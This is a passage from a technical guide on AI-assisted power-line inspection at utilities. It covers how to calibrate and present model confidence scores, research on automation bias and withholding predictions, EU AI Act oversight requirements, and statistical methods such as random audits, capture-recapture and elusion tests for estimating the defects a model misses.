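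A utility could measure the effect on its own inspectors with old images of defects that the model is known to have missed, mixed in with ordinary images. Some inspectors would see the images with the model's marks and others would see them without any. About 25 such defects in each condition would usually be enough to detect a fall from 80% to 40% in the share that inspectors find. Detecting a fall from 80% to 70% would take about 300 in each condition, more than most utilities are likely to have collected.

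## Presenting model scores to reviewers

Review software can show the confidence score beside a flag, turn it into a label such as "high", or leave it out. A reviewer who sees 0.8 next to a suspected crack will probably read it as an 80% chance that the crack is real, but at the example utility the chance could easily be 11%.

### What a score of 0.8 means

Training adjusts a model until defects in the training images score high and sound parts score low. That makes the scores useful for ranking, but they aren't probabilities. Large models can fit their training images almost perfectly, so their scores on new images tend to be too extreme. Developers also include far more defects in training sets than real lines have, because a model learns little from a few examples.

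A model is well calibrated when its confidence scores match the observed frequency of real defects. For example, about 80% of the possible defects it scores at 0.8 are real. To check calibration, a utility takes structures whose condition it knows, groups them by score, and compares each group's average score with the share that have a defect. A reliability diagram plots one point per group, with the average score on the horizontal axis and the share of real defects on the vertical axis. A calibrated model's points lie on the diagonal. Points below it show overconfidence, and points above it show underconfidence.

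Expected calibration error (ECE) reduces the diagram to one number:

ECE = sum over all groups of (n ÷ N) × |share of real defects − average score|

Here n is the number of structures in the group and N is the number in all groups together.

Suppose the example model was perfectly calibrated on a test set in which half the structures had a defect. Each structure gets the score of its highest-scoring possible defect, and the threshold is 0.5. In the real inspection, the 1,240 flags might then look like this.

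| Score | Flags | Real defects | Average score | Share that are real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 to 0.7 | 520 | 23 | 0.60 | 4% |
| 0.7 to 0.9 | 290 | 32 | 0.80 | 11% |
| 0.9 to 1 | 430 | 215 | 0.97 | 50% |

All three points lie far below the diagonal. The ECE is 0.42 × 0.56 + 0.23 × 0.69 + 0.35 × 0.47, or about 0.56, so the scores overstate the chance of a defect by 56 percentage points on average.

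The ECE depends heavily on which structures the utility includes. If the 8,760 unflagged structures have an average score of 0.10, the ECE over all 10,000 is only 0.15, and a vendor could truthfully quote either figure. A low ECE also doesn't prove that a model is useful. A model that gave every structure a score of 0.03 would have an ECE of zero at this utility, but its scores would not distinguish a broken crossarm from a new one.

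### Correcting for rare defects

The whole gap in the table comes from the difference in prevalence. In the test set, a score of 0.8 meant four defective structures for every sound one. On the real lines, sound structures are about 32 times as common as defective ones (97% against 3%), so the same score means four defective structures for every 32 sound ones, or 11%.

The general calculation uses odds, which are the chance that something is true divided by the chance that it isn't:

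1. Convert the score to odds: 0.8 ÷ 0.2 = 4.
2. Multiply by the odds of a defect on the real lines and divide by the odds in the test set: 4 × (0.03 ÷ 0.97) ÷ (0.5 ÷ 0.5) = 0.124.
3. Convert back to a probability: 0.124 ÷ 1.124 = 0.11.

A score of about 0.992 would correspond to an 80% chance of a defect at this utility. If the utility counted every tagged condition as a defect, prevalence would be about 25%, and a score of 0.8 would correspond to a 57% chance.

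This correction works only if nothing else has changed, so that defective structures still score as the defective test structures did, and sound ones as the sound ones did. If that is doubtful, the utility can recalibrate the model on its own inspection results. A common method is Platt scaling, named after the computer scientist John Platt. It takes the logarithm of the score's odds, x, and calculates

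probability = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(ax + b)).

A computer chooses the a and b that best fit structures of known condition. A value of a below 1 pulls extreme scores towards the middle, and b moves all scores up or down. The prevalence correction is the special case where a is 1 and b is −3.5.

As long as *a* is positive, Platt scaling leaves the order of the scores unchanged, so it can't help the model find more defects. But it can make the model miss some if nobody adjusts the threshold. In the example, the old threshold of 0.5 corresponds to 0.03 after scaling. A utility that kept the threshold at 0.5 after recalibrating would lose at least the 810 flags in the lower two groups, including 55 real defects.

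Recalibration also needs a lot of data. If a utility checks 50 flags that scored about 0.8 and finds six real defects, the true share could be from about 5% to 24%. The checks should include unflagged structures too, since otherwise the formula for low scores has to be extrapolated from high ones.

### How calibration breaks

When a utility uses the model in a new region, the prevalence of serious defects may change. If only 1% of structures there have a serious defect, the chance of a serious defect at a score of 0.8 is 4% instead of 11%. The prevalence correction can account for this if the utility has a reasonable estimate of the new rate.

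A new camera is harder to correct for. Its sharper pictures may make the grain of old wood look like cracking, or show real cracks more clearly than any training image did. Either effect shifts the scores of sound and defective structures, and measuring the shift requires newly labelled pictures from the new camera.

New equipment may make a model's scores unreliable for only some structures. Suppose a utility installs an unfamiliar bracket and the model gives 100 sound structures with that bracket a score of about 0.8. The share of structures at that score with real defects falls only from 11% to 8%, but the chance of a defect is close to zero on those 100 structures and still 11% on the others. Platt scaling can't separate the two groups because it uses only the score. The utility would need to check calibration for each type of equipment or retrain the model.

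Altering the flight plan can change a pole's score even when the pole hasn't changed. If the score is the highest given to any of the pole's pictures, halving the number of pictures, as SDG&E did, will lower some poles' scores.

### Whether showing the score helps

No utility seems to have tested how scores affect its reviewers, so the evidence comes from other tasks. Zhang, Liao and Bellamy (2020) asked people to predict, with help from a model, whether someone earned more than $50,000 a year. When people saw the model's confidence, they relied on the model more in cases where it was more likely to be right, but their decisions were no more accurate overall. Zhang and colleagues suggested that to improve accuracy, people also need knowledge the model lacks. An inspector at the pole may have such knowledge, but a desktop reviewer has only the pictures the model has already processed.

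*Does Calibration Affect Human Actions?* (2025) describes an experiment by Rechkemmer and Yin (2022) in which the confidence score on each prediction had little effect on people's trust. The model's stated accuracy and the accuracy people observed mattered more. Reviewers may therefore learn more from the model's record on their own lines than from a confidence score beside each flag.

Scores are most useful when they are high on the model's correct answers and low on its wrong ones. *Beyond Accuracy* (2025) calls this metacognitive sensitivity and argues that it improves the decisions people make with AI. Metacognitive sensitivity is separate from calibration. The example model's scores are badly calibrated, but they separate real flags from false ones well, since half of the flags scored above 0.9 are real and only 4% of those below 0.7 are. If 22% of flags were real at every score, displaying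 22% beside each one would be perfectly calibrated but wouldn't help the reviewer decide which to believe.

A high score also makes people more confident in their own decisions. In an experiment with about 200 people, *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) found that participants' confidence was 0.2 to 0.4 points higher on a seven-point scale when the AI's certainty was high. This effect was small, but it was larger than the effect of whether the advice was correct. Explaining the AI's output did not change how confident people were.

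Overconfident scores are not always harmful. *Does Calibration Affect Human Actions?* describes a 2022 experiment in which people made more accurate decisions when the model appeared more confident than it really was. Overconfidence could well help where people give a good model too little weight, as some of the Siemens factory workers did. It is less likely to help in the example, where precision is 22%. A reviewer who took those scores at face value would expect about 960 of the 1,240 flags to be real, but only 270 are. Some reviewers would send crews to poles that are in good condition. Others would soon notice that the scores are too high and ignore them all, including those above 0.9.

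Low scores can lead to the opposite mistake, even when they are accurate. A reviewer who sees "4%" beside a flag may dismiss it after a glance, although a structure with that score is about 13 times as likely to have a defect as an unflagged one. The lowest-scoring group in the table contains 23 real defects.

A high score may even make reviewers resist a flag. *Humans incorrectly reject confident accusatory AI judgments* (2025) reports this effect for accusatory judgments. A flag on a pole is not normally an accusation, but an inspector who has just passed that pole as sound may take it as one. This is another reason, though a speculative one, to have someone else review the flags in second reading.

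### When the software withholds an answer

A utility could instead hide the model's output when it is likely to be wrong, an approach researchers call selective prediction. Jabbour and colleagues tested this with clinicians.

Each clinician reviewed nine written cases, drawn from a set of 45 based on real patients with breathing failure. They judged whether pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease was a cause, and chose a treatment for each. The first three cases had no AI predictions. In the other six, 125 clinicians saw all the model's predictions, while the remaining 134 saw some of them replaced with a message that the model "defers to you".

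The researchers used the known diagnoses to decide which predictions to hide. They hid the wrong predictions and a few correct ones, which made up about 11% of the hidden predictions. A real system would have to rely on something like the model's own uncertainty, so it would hide more correct predictions and show some wrong ones. The study therefore tests selective prediction under unusually good conditions.

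| Decisions where the model was wrong | No AI | Prediction shown | Prediction hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct overall | 62% | 50% | 55% |
| Unneeded treatment given (false positive) | 40% | 55% | 41% |
| Needed treatment left out (false negative) | 31% | 41% | 42% |

Hiding the predictions removed almost all the extra unneeded treatments, but clinicians left out needed treatments as often as when they saw wrong predictions. The remaining gap in overall accuracy, 55% against 62%, could be due to chance, but the rise in false negatives from 31% to 42% was statistically significant.

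Clinicians in the second group had to confirm that a deferral was not a judgment about the patient before they could continue. Some apparently still took it as a "no". Jabbour and colleagues also suggest that showing predictions for some conditions made clinicians think of those conditions more readily than the ones whose predictions were hidden. False negatives rose by 13 percentage points among clinicians who had never used such a tool in practice, but by only 2 among those who had. Experience may help, although the experienced group was also older and included more physicians.

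There is some doubt about the result because everyone did the unaided cases first, so tiredness or practice could have affected the later ones. But to explain the result, either effect would have had to make clinicians miss more needed treatments without making them give more unneeded ones.

A utility reviewer faces a similar situation when the model draws a box around a pole's insulator but not its crossarm. The missing box may reassure the reviewer, with more justification than the clinicians had, because defects are rarer where the model detects none.

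If misses on unflagged structures rose by the same 11 percentage points, the example's inspector would find about 21, instead of 24, of the 30 defects the model missed. That is a much smaller loss than in the aircraft study, where marks may have halved detection. But the clinicians saw an on-screen reminder to decide for themselves, and most inspection software shows no such reminder for an unmarked crossarm.

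The result also suggests that labelling a blurred part "not assessed" may not be enough. A safer design would require the reviewer to mark that part as sound, defective or impossible to judge before closing the structure's record.

The clinicians' display also made scores look like probabilities. The researchers rescaled each disease's scores so that the cutoff for a positive prediction appeared as 50 out of 100. A displayed score of 60 therefore meant only that the model's output was above the cutoff, not that the patient had a 60% chance of the disease.

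### Choosing what the reviewer sees

Reviewing the 1,240 flagged structures takes 248 hours at PG&E's quality control speed of 12 minutes each. No utility seems to have published how much time different displays add, so the table uses assumed times.

| Design | Assumed extra time | Total in the example |
|---|---|---|
| A number or band beside each flag | None | None |
| The whole image without a box | 30 seconds per flagged structure | 10 hours |
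| A recorded judgement before the box appears | 1 minute per flagged structure | 21 hours |
| A reason for each dismissal | 20 seconds per dismissal | 5.5 hours |

None of the experiments described here compared numerical scores with bands, so how to present the score is a matter of judgement. Raw scores are the worst choice, because reviewers will read them as probabilities. A band based on past results, such as "about 1 in 9 flags like this were real", would be clearer. It combines the score with the model's observed record, which Rechkemmer and Yin found had more influence on trust.

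Bands can also encourage reviewers to rush. If reviewers spent half as long on the lowest band, they would save 52 hours but hurry through 23 real defects. Hiding the score avoids this, but reviewers then can't use it to tell which flags are most likely to be real. A reasonable compromise is to hide the score until the reviewer has made a first judgement.

The Siemens heatmap results favour drawing a box around the flagged area over showing the whole image without one. A thin outline that the reviewer can switch off would avoid the problem in Mighty's aircraft study, where the grid covered small defects. Without a box, the reviewer has to search the whole image and may find a second defect, but may also miss what the model flagged and dismiss a correct flag.

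Having reviewers make a judgement before they see the model's output is the best way to learn what they can find alone, but the evidence that it improves their decisions is weak. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), people answered difficult questions, then saw an AI's answer, and then its explanation. Their accuracy rose from 37.0% to 49.8% after they saw the answer and was 48.8% after the explanation. Participants knew the AI had been right about 76% of the time in the past, so they probably gave its answers too little weight. The sample was only about 27 people, judging by the reported statistics.

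Recording an answer first doesn't stop people from abandoning it. In *The explanation makes sense* (2026), people classified news articles alone and then with an AI's help. When the AI's answer was completely wrong, their agreement with the reference labels fell from 26% to 18%. They generally became more confident whether the AI was right or wrong. These figures don't include people who saw the AI's answer from the start, so they don't show whether recording a judgement first reduces deference to the AI.

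Looking at the evidence before the model's score does not seem to be enough to prevent automation bias. Clinicians in the study by Jabbour and colleagues read each case before they saw any prediction, but they recorded no decision until after they had seen one, and wrong predictions still lowered their accuracy.

The software should keep the inspector's first judgement as well as the final one. If an inspector records a split crossarm and then withdraws it because the model drew no box there, a second person should look at the picture before the finding is removed.

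In a full inspection, recording first takes less time than a separate second reading. The inspector in the example would have to reconsider 1,024 flagged structures where they had first recorded no defect. At a minute each, that would take 17 hours, whereas a different reviewer who opened every picture would need about 205. However, the inspectors would be judging their own misses.

Utilities could require reviewers to give a reason for each flag they dismiss, though this seems not to have been tested directly in inspection. It could make reviewers think again before rejecting a correct flag, and the reasons would show which false alarms share a cause, such as an unusual bracket. But extra work can also discourage people from correcting an AI, as the experiment in the *International AI Safety Report* found. If reviewers must write a sentence to dismiss a flag but only click once to confirm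 it, some will confirm doubtful flags. Letting them choose from a short list of reasons that includes "cannot tell", and adding a similar step for confirmations, would reduce that risk.

### What the EU AI Act requires

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act, which covers AI systems that the Act classifies as high-risk, mentions automation bias by name. The people who oversee such a system must be able to remain aware of the tendency to rely too much on its output, interpret that output correctly, and override it (European Commission, *Article 14*). A display that showed a score of 0.8 for an 11% chance, with no explanation, would be hard to reconcile with the requirement on interpretation.

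Awareness is a modest goal, because Bertović's warnings did little to change how trainees rated the software. The article also places most of the duty on the provider, the company that develops the system. *Automation bias in the AI Act* argues that this focus doesn't adequately address design and context as causes of the bias. For example, a provider can't set the daily quota or decide who looks at unflagged images. A utility that develops a model for its own use is both provider and user.

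It is unclear whether the Act treats inspection triage, in which a model sorts images for human review, as high-risk. Annex III, the Act's list of high-risk uses, covers AI systems in electricity supply only if they are intended as safety components. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, which amended the Act in July 2026, redefined that term. A safety component now either serves to prevent or reduce risks to people or property, or would endanger them if it failed.

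The European Commission's *Critical Infrastructure* gives draft examples of which systems count as high-risk. It excludes image checks of newly installed electricity meters, predictive maintenance, and outage warnings that are only one precaution among several. It includes a system that recognises heavy objects on weak bridges, because a failure could leave a possible collapse undetected. No example covers power-line inspection. The law firm McCann FitzGerald, in *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight*, describes the draft conditions for high-risk status in infrastructure as narrow.

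Based on these examples, second reading probably falls outside the high-risk rules, because the model adds a precaution to an inspection that people have already completed. The Act also exempts systems that only improve the result of completed human work, as long as they pose no significant risk. Filtering is harder to classify, because if nobody looks at the unflagged images, the model may be the only safeguard against a particular crack until the next inspection. The European Commission says its examples are not exhaustive and may be revised, so a utility that plans to filter in the EU should get legal advice.

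If a triage system counts as high-risk under Annex III, Article 14 applies from 2 December 2027. The July amendment postponed this from 2 August 2026, partly because the technical standards were late. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026) confirms the new date and reports that most of the standards are still unfinished. AI systems in regulated products such as lifts have until 2 August 2028.

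A type of system lawfully on the EU market before the new requirements apply to it can stay in use without meeting them until its design changes significantly. The amendment doesn't specify whether retraining a model on new inspection images counts as such a change.

Providers and users of any AI system in the EU must already take measures to support AI literacy among the staff who work with it, whatever the system's classification. For a utility, these measures could include teaching reviewers what a model score of 0.8 means on its own lines.

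## Estimating missed defects from a sample of unflagged images

The example utility's reviewers confirmed 243 defects. Another 30, which the utility does not know about, are among the 8,760 structures the model left unflagged. Reviewing all 8,760 would take about 219 person-days at PG&E's quality control speed of 40 a day. The utility can estimate the number of missed defects with much less work by reviewing a random sample, provided the sample is large enough.

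### Drawing the sample

The reviewers who check the sample are called auditors here, to distinguish them from the people who review flags. The procedure has five steps.

1. List the unflagged structures. The list should cover one version of the model at one threshold, and the utility should fix it before anyone starts reviewing. Structures with unusable pictures belong on a separate list.
2. Let a computer pick structures at random. The utility should draw structures, not single images, because a crack may be visible in only one of a pole's 20 pictures. It should also keep every structure the computer picks, even one that is tedious to review.
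3. Mix in some flagged structures, and have auditors examine every picture of each structure with the model's boxes and scores hidden.
4. Have a second person confirm each reported defect, at the pole if necessary.
5. Scale up the result:

estimated missed defects = unflagged structures × defects found ÷ structures sampled.

The confirmation step matters because real defects are rare in this group. If auditors wrongly reported a defect on 0.5% of sound structures, a sample of 3,000 would produce about 15 false findings and 10 real ones. Counting them all would raise the estimate from 29 missed defects to 73.

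Sampling whole lines instead of single structures would make the sample less informative. Poles on the same line are often the same age and have the same installer and brackets, so inspecting 50 neighbouring poles may reveal little more than inspecting five. Field inspectors have a good reason to accept this because it reduces travel, but that reason doesn't apply to auditors reviewing images at a desk.

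The utility has to repair the defects the auditors find. It can also train the model on them, but it then needs a new sample to estimate how many defects the retrained model misses.

### What a clean sample means

Suppose the auditors review 300 structures and find nothing. The model may still have missed many defects, and a short calculation shows how many.

If a share p of the unflagged structures is defective, the chance that one randomly drawn structure is sound is 1 − p. The chance that all n structures in the sample are sound is about (1 − p)^n. The largest p that is still plausible after a clean sample is the one that makes this chance 5%:

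(1 − p)^n = 0.05

n × ln(1 − p) = ln(0.05) ≈ −3

When p is small, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so p ≈ 3 ÷ n. This is the rule of three, which *Missing data as data* credits to Hanley and Lippman-Hand. If a sample of n structures shows no defects, the 95% upper limit on the share of defective structures is about 3 ÷ n.

If a sample of 300 contains no defects, the upper limit is 1%, or about 88 of the 8,760 structures. With 270 correct flags, the model's sensitivity could be as low as 75% (270 out of 358).

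A random sample of 300 structures is also quite likely to contain no defects. If 30 of the 8,760 structures are defective, the chance of drawing none of them is about (1 − 30/8,760)^300, or 36%. A utility could then truthfully report "no missed defects in a random audit of 300 structures" while about 30 defects remained on its lines.

| Structures sampled | Person-days at 40 a day | Average number of defects in the sample | Chance of a clean sample | Upper limit on missed defects if clean |
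|---|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 7.5 | 1 | 36% | 88 |
| 1,000 | 25 | 3.4 | 3% | 26 |
| 3,000 | 75 | 10 | Almost zero | 9 |

The rule is too pessimistic when the sample covers most of the population. *Missing data as data* gives the example of a city where nobody reports a burglary. The lack of reports is much more convincing if 99% of residents have answered than if 10% have. If the example utility had reviewed 90% of its unflagged structures and found nothing, two missed defects would both have to be in the remaining 10%, and the chance of that is only 1%.

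The same rule applies to each type of defect. If a sample of 3,000 contains ten missed defects but no Level 1 emergencies, there could still be about nine emergencies among the unflagged structures. An audit can therefore estimate the total number of serious defects reasonably well but the number of the most dangerous ones very poorly.

### Choosing a sample size

Suppose the utility audits 3,000 of its 8,760 unflagged structures and finds ten defects. Scaling up gives 8,760 × 10 ÷ 3,000, or about 29 missed defects. If the model correctly flagged 270 defects, its estimated sensitivity is 270 ÷ (270 + 29), or about 90%.

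The sample could easily have contained 7 or 14 defects by chance instead of 10. The 95% confidence interval runs from about 14 to 54 missed defects, or a sensitivity of roughly 83% to 95%. The true interval is slightly narrower because the sample covers a third of the unflagged structures. Reviewing the sample takes 75 person-days, more than twice the 31 needed to review all the flags.

Lawyers who search large collections for relevant documents have the same difficulty with rare targets. According to *Heuristic Stopping Rules For Technology-Assisted Review* (2021), estimating to within 5 percentage points what share of the relevant documents a search has found takes a random sample containing roughly 385 relevant ones. At the example's prevalence of 3%, the equivalent sample would be about 12,800 structures, more than the utility has.

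That figure assumes the worst case, a true share near 50%. If the share is near 90%, about 138 defective structures are enough, but finding them would still require sampling about 4,600 structures from the whole system. Auditing only the unflagged structures takes less work because people have already reviewed the flagged ones.

A utility may only need to know whether the model meets a target. *Certifying One-Phase Technology-Assisted Reviews* (2021) describes a target-based stopping rule for legal searches, which ends the review once there is enough confidence that it has found the required share of documents. Under this rule, a larger sample lets the review stop earlier instead of making the estimate more precise.

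Suppose the example utility wants 95% confidence that the model's sensitivity is at least 80%, which allows about 67 missed defects. With a sample of 1,000 unflagged images, the model passes only if auditors find at most two defects. A model with a true sensitivity of 90% would fail this test about two times in three. With a sample of 3,000, up to 15 defects are allowed, and the same model would pass about 94% of the time. If the utility repeated a failed audit until the model passed, it would no longer have 95% confidence in the result.

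Spreading the 3,000 reviews over a year, at 250 a month, would make the work easier to staff. A single month's result would be weak evidence, since reviewers would find no defects in about 40% of months even with 30 defects present. The utility could combine the monthly results only if the model, threshold and camera stayed the same.

### Sampling some structures more heavily

Missed defects are more common among structures that scored just below the threshold. In the earlier comparison of two thresholds, the lower one added 1,470 structures to the queue, of which 15 were defective, or about one in 98. The higher threshold leaves these structures unflagged, along with 7,290 lower-scoring ones that also contain 15 defects, or one in 486.

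The utility could therefore audit 1,000 of the 1,470 near misses and 2,000 of the rest. On average it would find about ten defects among the near misses and four among the rest. Scaling up all 14 as if they came from one simple random sample would give an estimate of 41 missed defects, which is too high because the audit sampled a larger share of the near misses, where defects are more common.

To correct for this, the utility gives each defect a weight equal to 1 divided by its structure's chance of selection. A near miss has a 1,000 in 1,470 chance, so each defect found there counts as 1.47. A defect in the other group counts as 7,290 ÷ 2,000, or about 3.65. The estimate is then

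10 × 1.47 + 4 × 3.65 ≈ 29.

The estimate is only about 10% more precise than one from a simple random sample of the same size. The bigger benefit is that auditors find 14 defects instead of 10, and crews can repair them.

The same weighting works for structures where a failure could start a large fire. If the riskiest 15% of the unflagged structures number about 1,300, the utility could audit half of them. If five of them had a missed defect, the chance that all five fell outside the sample would be about 3%, so finding no defects in the sample would be fairly strong evidence that there were fewer than five.

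Weighting cannot correct for structures that had no chance of selection. An audit of only the near misses, where defects are easiest to find, would therefore estimate 15 missed defects and leave out the other 15. The omitted defects could include hazards the model never learned to recognise, such as a metal fence touching a steel pole, which may score close to zero.

A very small sample of the low-scoring structures is not enough either. If the utility audited 73 of the 7,290, each defect found would count as 100 in the estimate. About 86% of such audits would find no defects, giving an estimate of zero for this group. Most of the others would find one, giving an estimate of 100. These estimates would be correct on average over many audits, but the utility carries out only one.

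Weighting also requires knowing every structure's chance of selection. If experienced inspectors pick poles that look suspicious, they may find many defects, but the utility can't weight those defects because it doesn't know how likely each pole was to be picked. It should treat these picks as an extra search and leave them out of the estimate.

### When auditors miss defects

*Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a framework for medical researchers, recommends asking how thoroughly a study looked for harm before drawing conclusions from its finding none. The same question applies to the audit, because the calculations so far assume that auditors find every defect in the sample.

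Suppose they find 80%, like the example's unaided inspector. If the sample of 3,000 contains ten defects, they find eight, and scaling up gives 23 missed defects instead of 29. Dividing by the auditors' detection rate corrects this:

estimated missed defects = unflagged structures × defects found ÷ (structures sampled × detection rate).

The rule of three changes in the same way, to 3 ÷ (n × detection rate).

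| Auditors' detection rate | Chance that a sample of 300 appears clean | Upper limit on missed defects if it does |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 36% | 88 |
| 80% | 44% | 110 |
| 50% | 60% | 175 |

The accuracy of the correction depends on the auditors' detection rate, which is hard to measure. A rate measured on ordinary defects is probably too high, because the defects that a model misses are likely to be harder to see. Auditors also tend to miss more when defects are rare. If the utility assumes a rate of 80% and the true rate is 60%, auditors find six of the ten defects, the corrected estimate is 22 missed defects, and the model appears to have a sensitivity of 92%.

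If two auditors review each structure and each independently finds 80% of the defects, together they find 96%, so the estimate needs only a small correction for defects that both miss. Adding the second auditor would double the work to 150 person-days.

An audit of images estimates only the defects that a careful person could have found in them. Corrections based on photographs therefore cannot account for defects that no photograph shows, such as decay in a pole that looks sound from every angle.

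### Comparing what two readers find

When two people search the same images independently, comparing their findings also helps estimate how many defects both missed. Ecologists use this method, called capture-recapture, to estimate animal populations. They catch, mark and release some animals, then later check how many animals in a second catch are marked.

Suppose one reader finds 90 defects, another finds 80, and 72 are on both lists. The second reader found 72 of the first reader's 90, or 80%. If the second reader also found 80% of all defects, the 80 on that list are 80% of the total, so the total is 100. In general,

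estimated total = first reader's finds × second reader's finds ÷ shared finds = 90 × 80 ÷ 72 = 100.

Together the readers found 98 different defects (90 + 80 − 72), so the estimate implies that both missed two.

The method works only if the second reader is no more likely to find a defect the first reader found than one the first reader missed. But some defects are obvious and others are half hidden, and both readers tend to find the obvious ones. Suppose there are still 100 defects and the readers still find 90 and 80, but they share 78. The estimate is now 90 × 80 ÷ 78, or about 92. The readers have found 92 different defects between them, so almost none seem to be missing, even though both readers missed the same eight.

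The confidence interval does not reflect this. With 78 shared finds, it runs only from about 92 to 94, because close agreement between readers makes the estimate look precise. Capture-recapture is therefore most useful as a lower limit. The utility should probably believe an estimate that many defects remain, but an estimate near zero could just mean that both readers miss the same defects.

Separating easy defects from hard ones can reduce the bias. Suppose 80 of the 100 defects are on fully visible parts and 20 are on partly hidden ones.

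| | First reader | Second reader | Shared | Estimated total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully visible | 80 | 76 | 76 | 80 |
| Partly hidden | 10 | 4 | 2 | 20 |
| Calculated together | 90 | 80 | 78 | 92 |

Calculating each group separately gives the correct total of 100, but the estimate for hidden parts depends on just two shared finds. The estimate would be 40 with one shared find and 13 with three.

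Failing to match the same defect across the two lists raises the estimate instead. If one reader writes "split crossarm" and the other writes "damaged wood" for the same defect, the number of shared finds falls. With 65 matches instead of 72, the estimate rises from 100 to 111. False findings also raise the estimate, because the other reader is unlikely to report the same ones.

Under second reading, the inspector and the model can serve as the two readers. In the example, the inspector finds 240 defects and the model correctly flags 270. If their misses are independent, both find 216 of the same defects, and the estimate is 240 × 270 ÷ 216, or 300, which is correct. If the inspector overlooked all 30 defects that the model missed, both find 240 of the same defects, and the estimate is 270, which leaves out those 30. A random sample could still reveal some of them if the auditors notice defects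 that the inspector didn't.

With more than two readers, a utility can use an estimator developed by the statistician Anne Chao. It compares the number of defects that exactly one reader found (f₁) with the number that exactly two found (f₂). With many readers, the estimated number that everyone missed is about

f₁² ÷ (2 × f₂).

If 12 defects were found once and 18 twice, about four remain undetected. This estimate is a lower limit when some defects are harder to find than others.

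*Using Chao's Estimator as a Stopping Criterion for Technology-Assisted Review* (2024) applied the method to document searches to estimate how many relevant documents reviewers had yet to find. In simulations, a cautious version that stops only when the confidence interval meets the target found about as many relevant documents as earlier methods with less work. The method needed a new way of selecting documents, because the usual practice of reading the highest-scoring ones first does not suit such estimators. A utility would have a similar problem if it sent its second reader only the model's top-scoring images.

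### The elusion test in legal document review

Auditing what a model discards is already common in lawsuits, where each side may have to hand over its relevant documents. A company with millions of emails can use software to rank them by likely relevance and have people read only the top-ranked ones. The unread ones form a discard pile, or null set. *There Is No One-Size-Fits-All Sample Size Appropriate for TAR Validation*, published by ACEDS, an association of legal search specialists, defines an elusion test as a random sample of documents that the company plans neither to hand over nor to have people review. The share of relevant documents in the sample estimates the share in the whole pile.

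Elusion tests became popular partly because they are easy to interpret and require less review than other checks. Lawyers have also used them to estimate the share of all relevant documents that a search found, but that estimate can be badly wrong. The usual calculation divides the number of documents that reviewers marked relevant by that number plus the estimated number of relevant documents in the discard pile. It leaves out relevant documents that reviewers read and wrongly rejected.

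The example utility could make the same mistake. Its reviewers confirmed 243 defects, and it estimates from its audit that 29 more are among the unflagged structures. Dividing 243 by the total of 272 gives 89%, but the process found 243 of 300 defects, or 81%. The calculation leaves out the 27 defects that were flagged but that reviewers wrongly dismissed.

The error can be large when reviewers are less accurate. ACEDS's *The Elusion Illusion and the AI Revolution* describes a hypothetical case of 5 million documents in which the elusion calculation gives 76% but the correct figure is 37%. The two differ mainly because reviewers wrongly rejected 300,000 relevant documents, while the discard pile contained only 80,000 relevant ones.

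Real reviews show the same problem. The article describes a 2024 study of a 169,000-document review by O'Halloran and colleagues, who found that the elusion method overstated the share of relevant documents found by 16 to 36 percentage points in five comparisons. In June 2026 the law firm Redgrave described a case where the elusion sample contained no relevant documents, so the software reported that the search had found 100% of them. An expert reviewed a random sample of the whole collection, without knowing how the process had treated each document, and estimated that the search had found 64%.

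Douglas Forrest, who wrote the article, has advised plaintiffs' lawyers, who usually want stricter checks on what the other side hands over. But courts have reached similar conclusions. In lawsuits over sexual assaults by Uber drivers and over insulin prices, judges rejected the defendants' plans to rely on an elusion sample alone and required samples of the documents that reviewers had accepted and rejected, as well as those nobody had read. Forrest lists both lawsuits among the cases he has advised on.

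The definition of the discard pile can also solve part of the problem. Sidley, a law firm, describes a patent dispute over a neck-worn fan in which the discard pile, or null set, included documents that reviewers had rejected. Relativity's *Project Validation and Elusion Testing*, the manual for a widely used legal search program, offers one test that samples only the discard pile and another that samples the entire project. A utility buying inspection software should ask which kind of test the software's audit function runs.

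For the example utility, sampling the dismissed flags takes little work. There are 997 of them, and about one in 37 is a real defect, compared with one in 292 unflagged structures.

| Group | Structures | Reviewed in the audit | Defects found | Estimated defects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confirmed flags | 243 | All, by repair crews | 243 | 243 |
| Dismissed flags | 997 | 300 | 8 | 27 |
| Unflagged | 8,760 | 3,000 | 10 | 29 |

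The estimated total is 299 defects. The model flagged 270 of them, or 90%, and the whole process found 243, or 81%. Without the sample of dismissed flags, the utility could not know that 270 flags were correct, so it could not calculate either percentage properly. This extra sample takes seven and a half person-days, a tenth of the time needed for the unflagged structures. It also helps the utility decide whether to improve the model or the review. In this case the losses are almost equal, with an estimated 29 defects missed by the model and 27 lost in review.

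### What utilities have published

No utility seems to have published the results of a random sample of unflagged images. This may be partly because few utilities use models to filter images for human review. SDG&E, for example, uses its models as a second reader, so it has less reason to worry about unflagged structures.

SDG&E has come closest to a comparison of two readers. Kaminsky (2026), in *Supplemental Testimony of Jennifer Kaminsky*, says the company kept drone and ground inspections separate partly to create an "independent verification dataset". A 2022 study attached to the testimony covered 125,094 inspections from late 2019 to 2021. Drone inspections led to wildfire-related findings 20.78% of the time, and detailed ground inspections 10.38%. The published comparison doesn't include the number of defects that both programmes found, which is needed to estimate how many both missed.

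Even with that number, the estimate would be doubtful, because capture-recapture assumes that both readers had the same defects to find, and SDG&E repaired many of them between inspections. The state's wildfire-safety office credited the drone programme with a 62% drop in the issues that later ground inspections found in the most fire-prone zone in 2021. A repaired defect cannot appear on both lists, so the estimated total would be too high.

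The two programmes would also need a common definition of a defect. In Kaminsky's own table, detailed ground inspections found fire or safety issues on about 3% of poles in those years, less than a third of the study's figure, so the table and the study evidently counted different things.

The study also used a predictive model to estimate that further drone inspections of the 22,116 structures most likely to have a problem would reveal about 4,005 wildfire-related issues and leave about 2,699 undiscovered on the remaining structures. The model was trained on earlier inspection findings, using data such as a pole's age and the time since its last inspection. Its predictions therefore leave out any damage that inspectors regularly overlook, which a careful audit might find.

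SDG&E probably already has the data for a better estimate. Its image models check finished inspections, so it could count the defects that inspectors found, the defects that the models correctly flagged, and the defects that both found. The estimate would probably be too low, because the early image models also learned from inspectors' findings.

A joint project could also provide the data. Kaminsky reports that SDG&E, PG&E and Southern California Edison shared images of distribution poles to test whether SDG&E's models work on the other companies' equipment, but gives no results. PG&E and Edison could run an elusion test by having their own inspectors, whose findings were not used to train SDG&E's models, examine a random sample of the poles those models did not flag.

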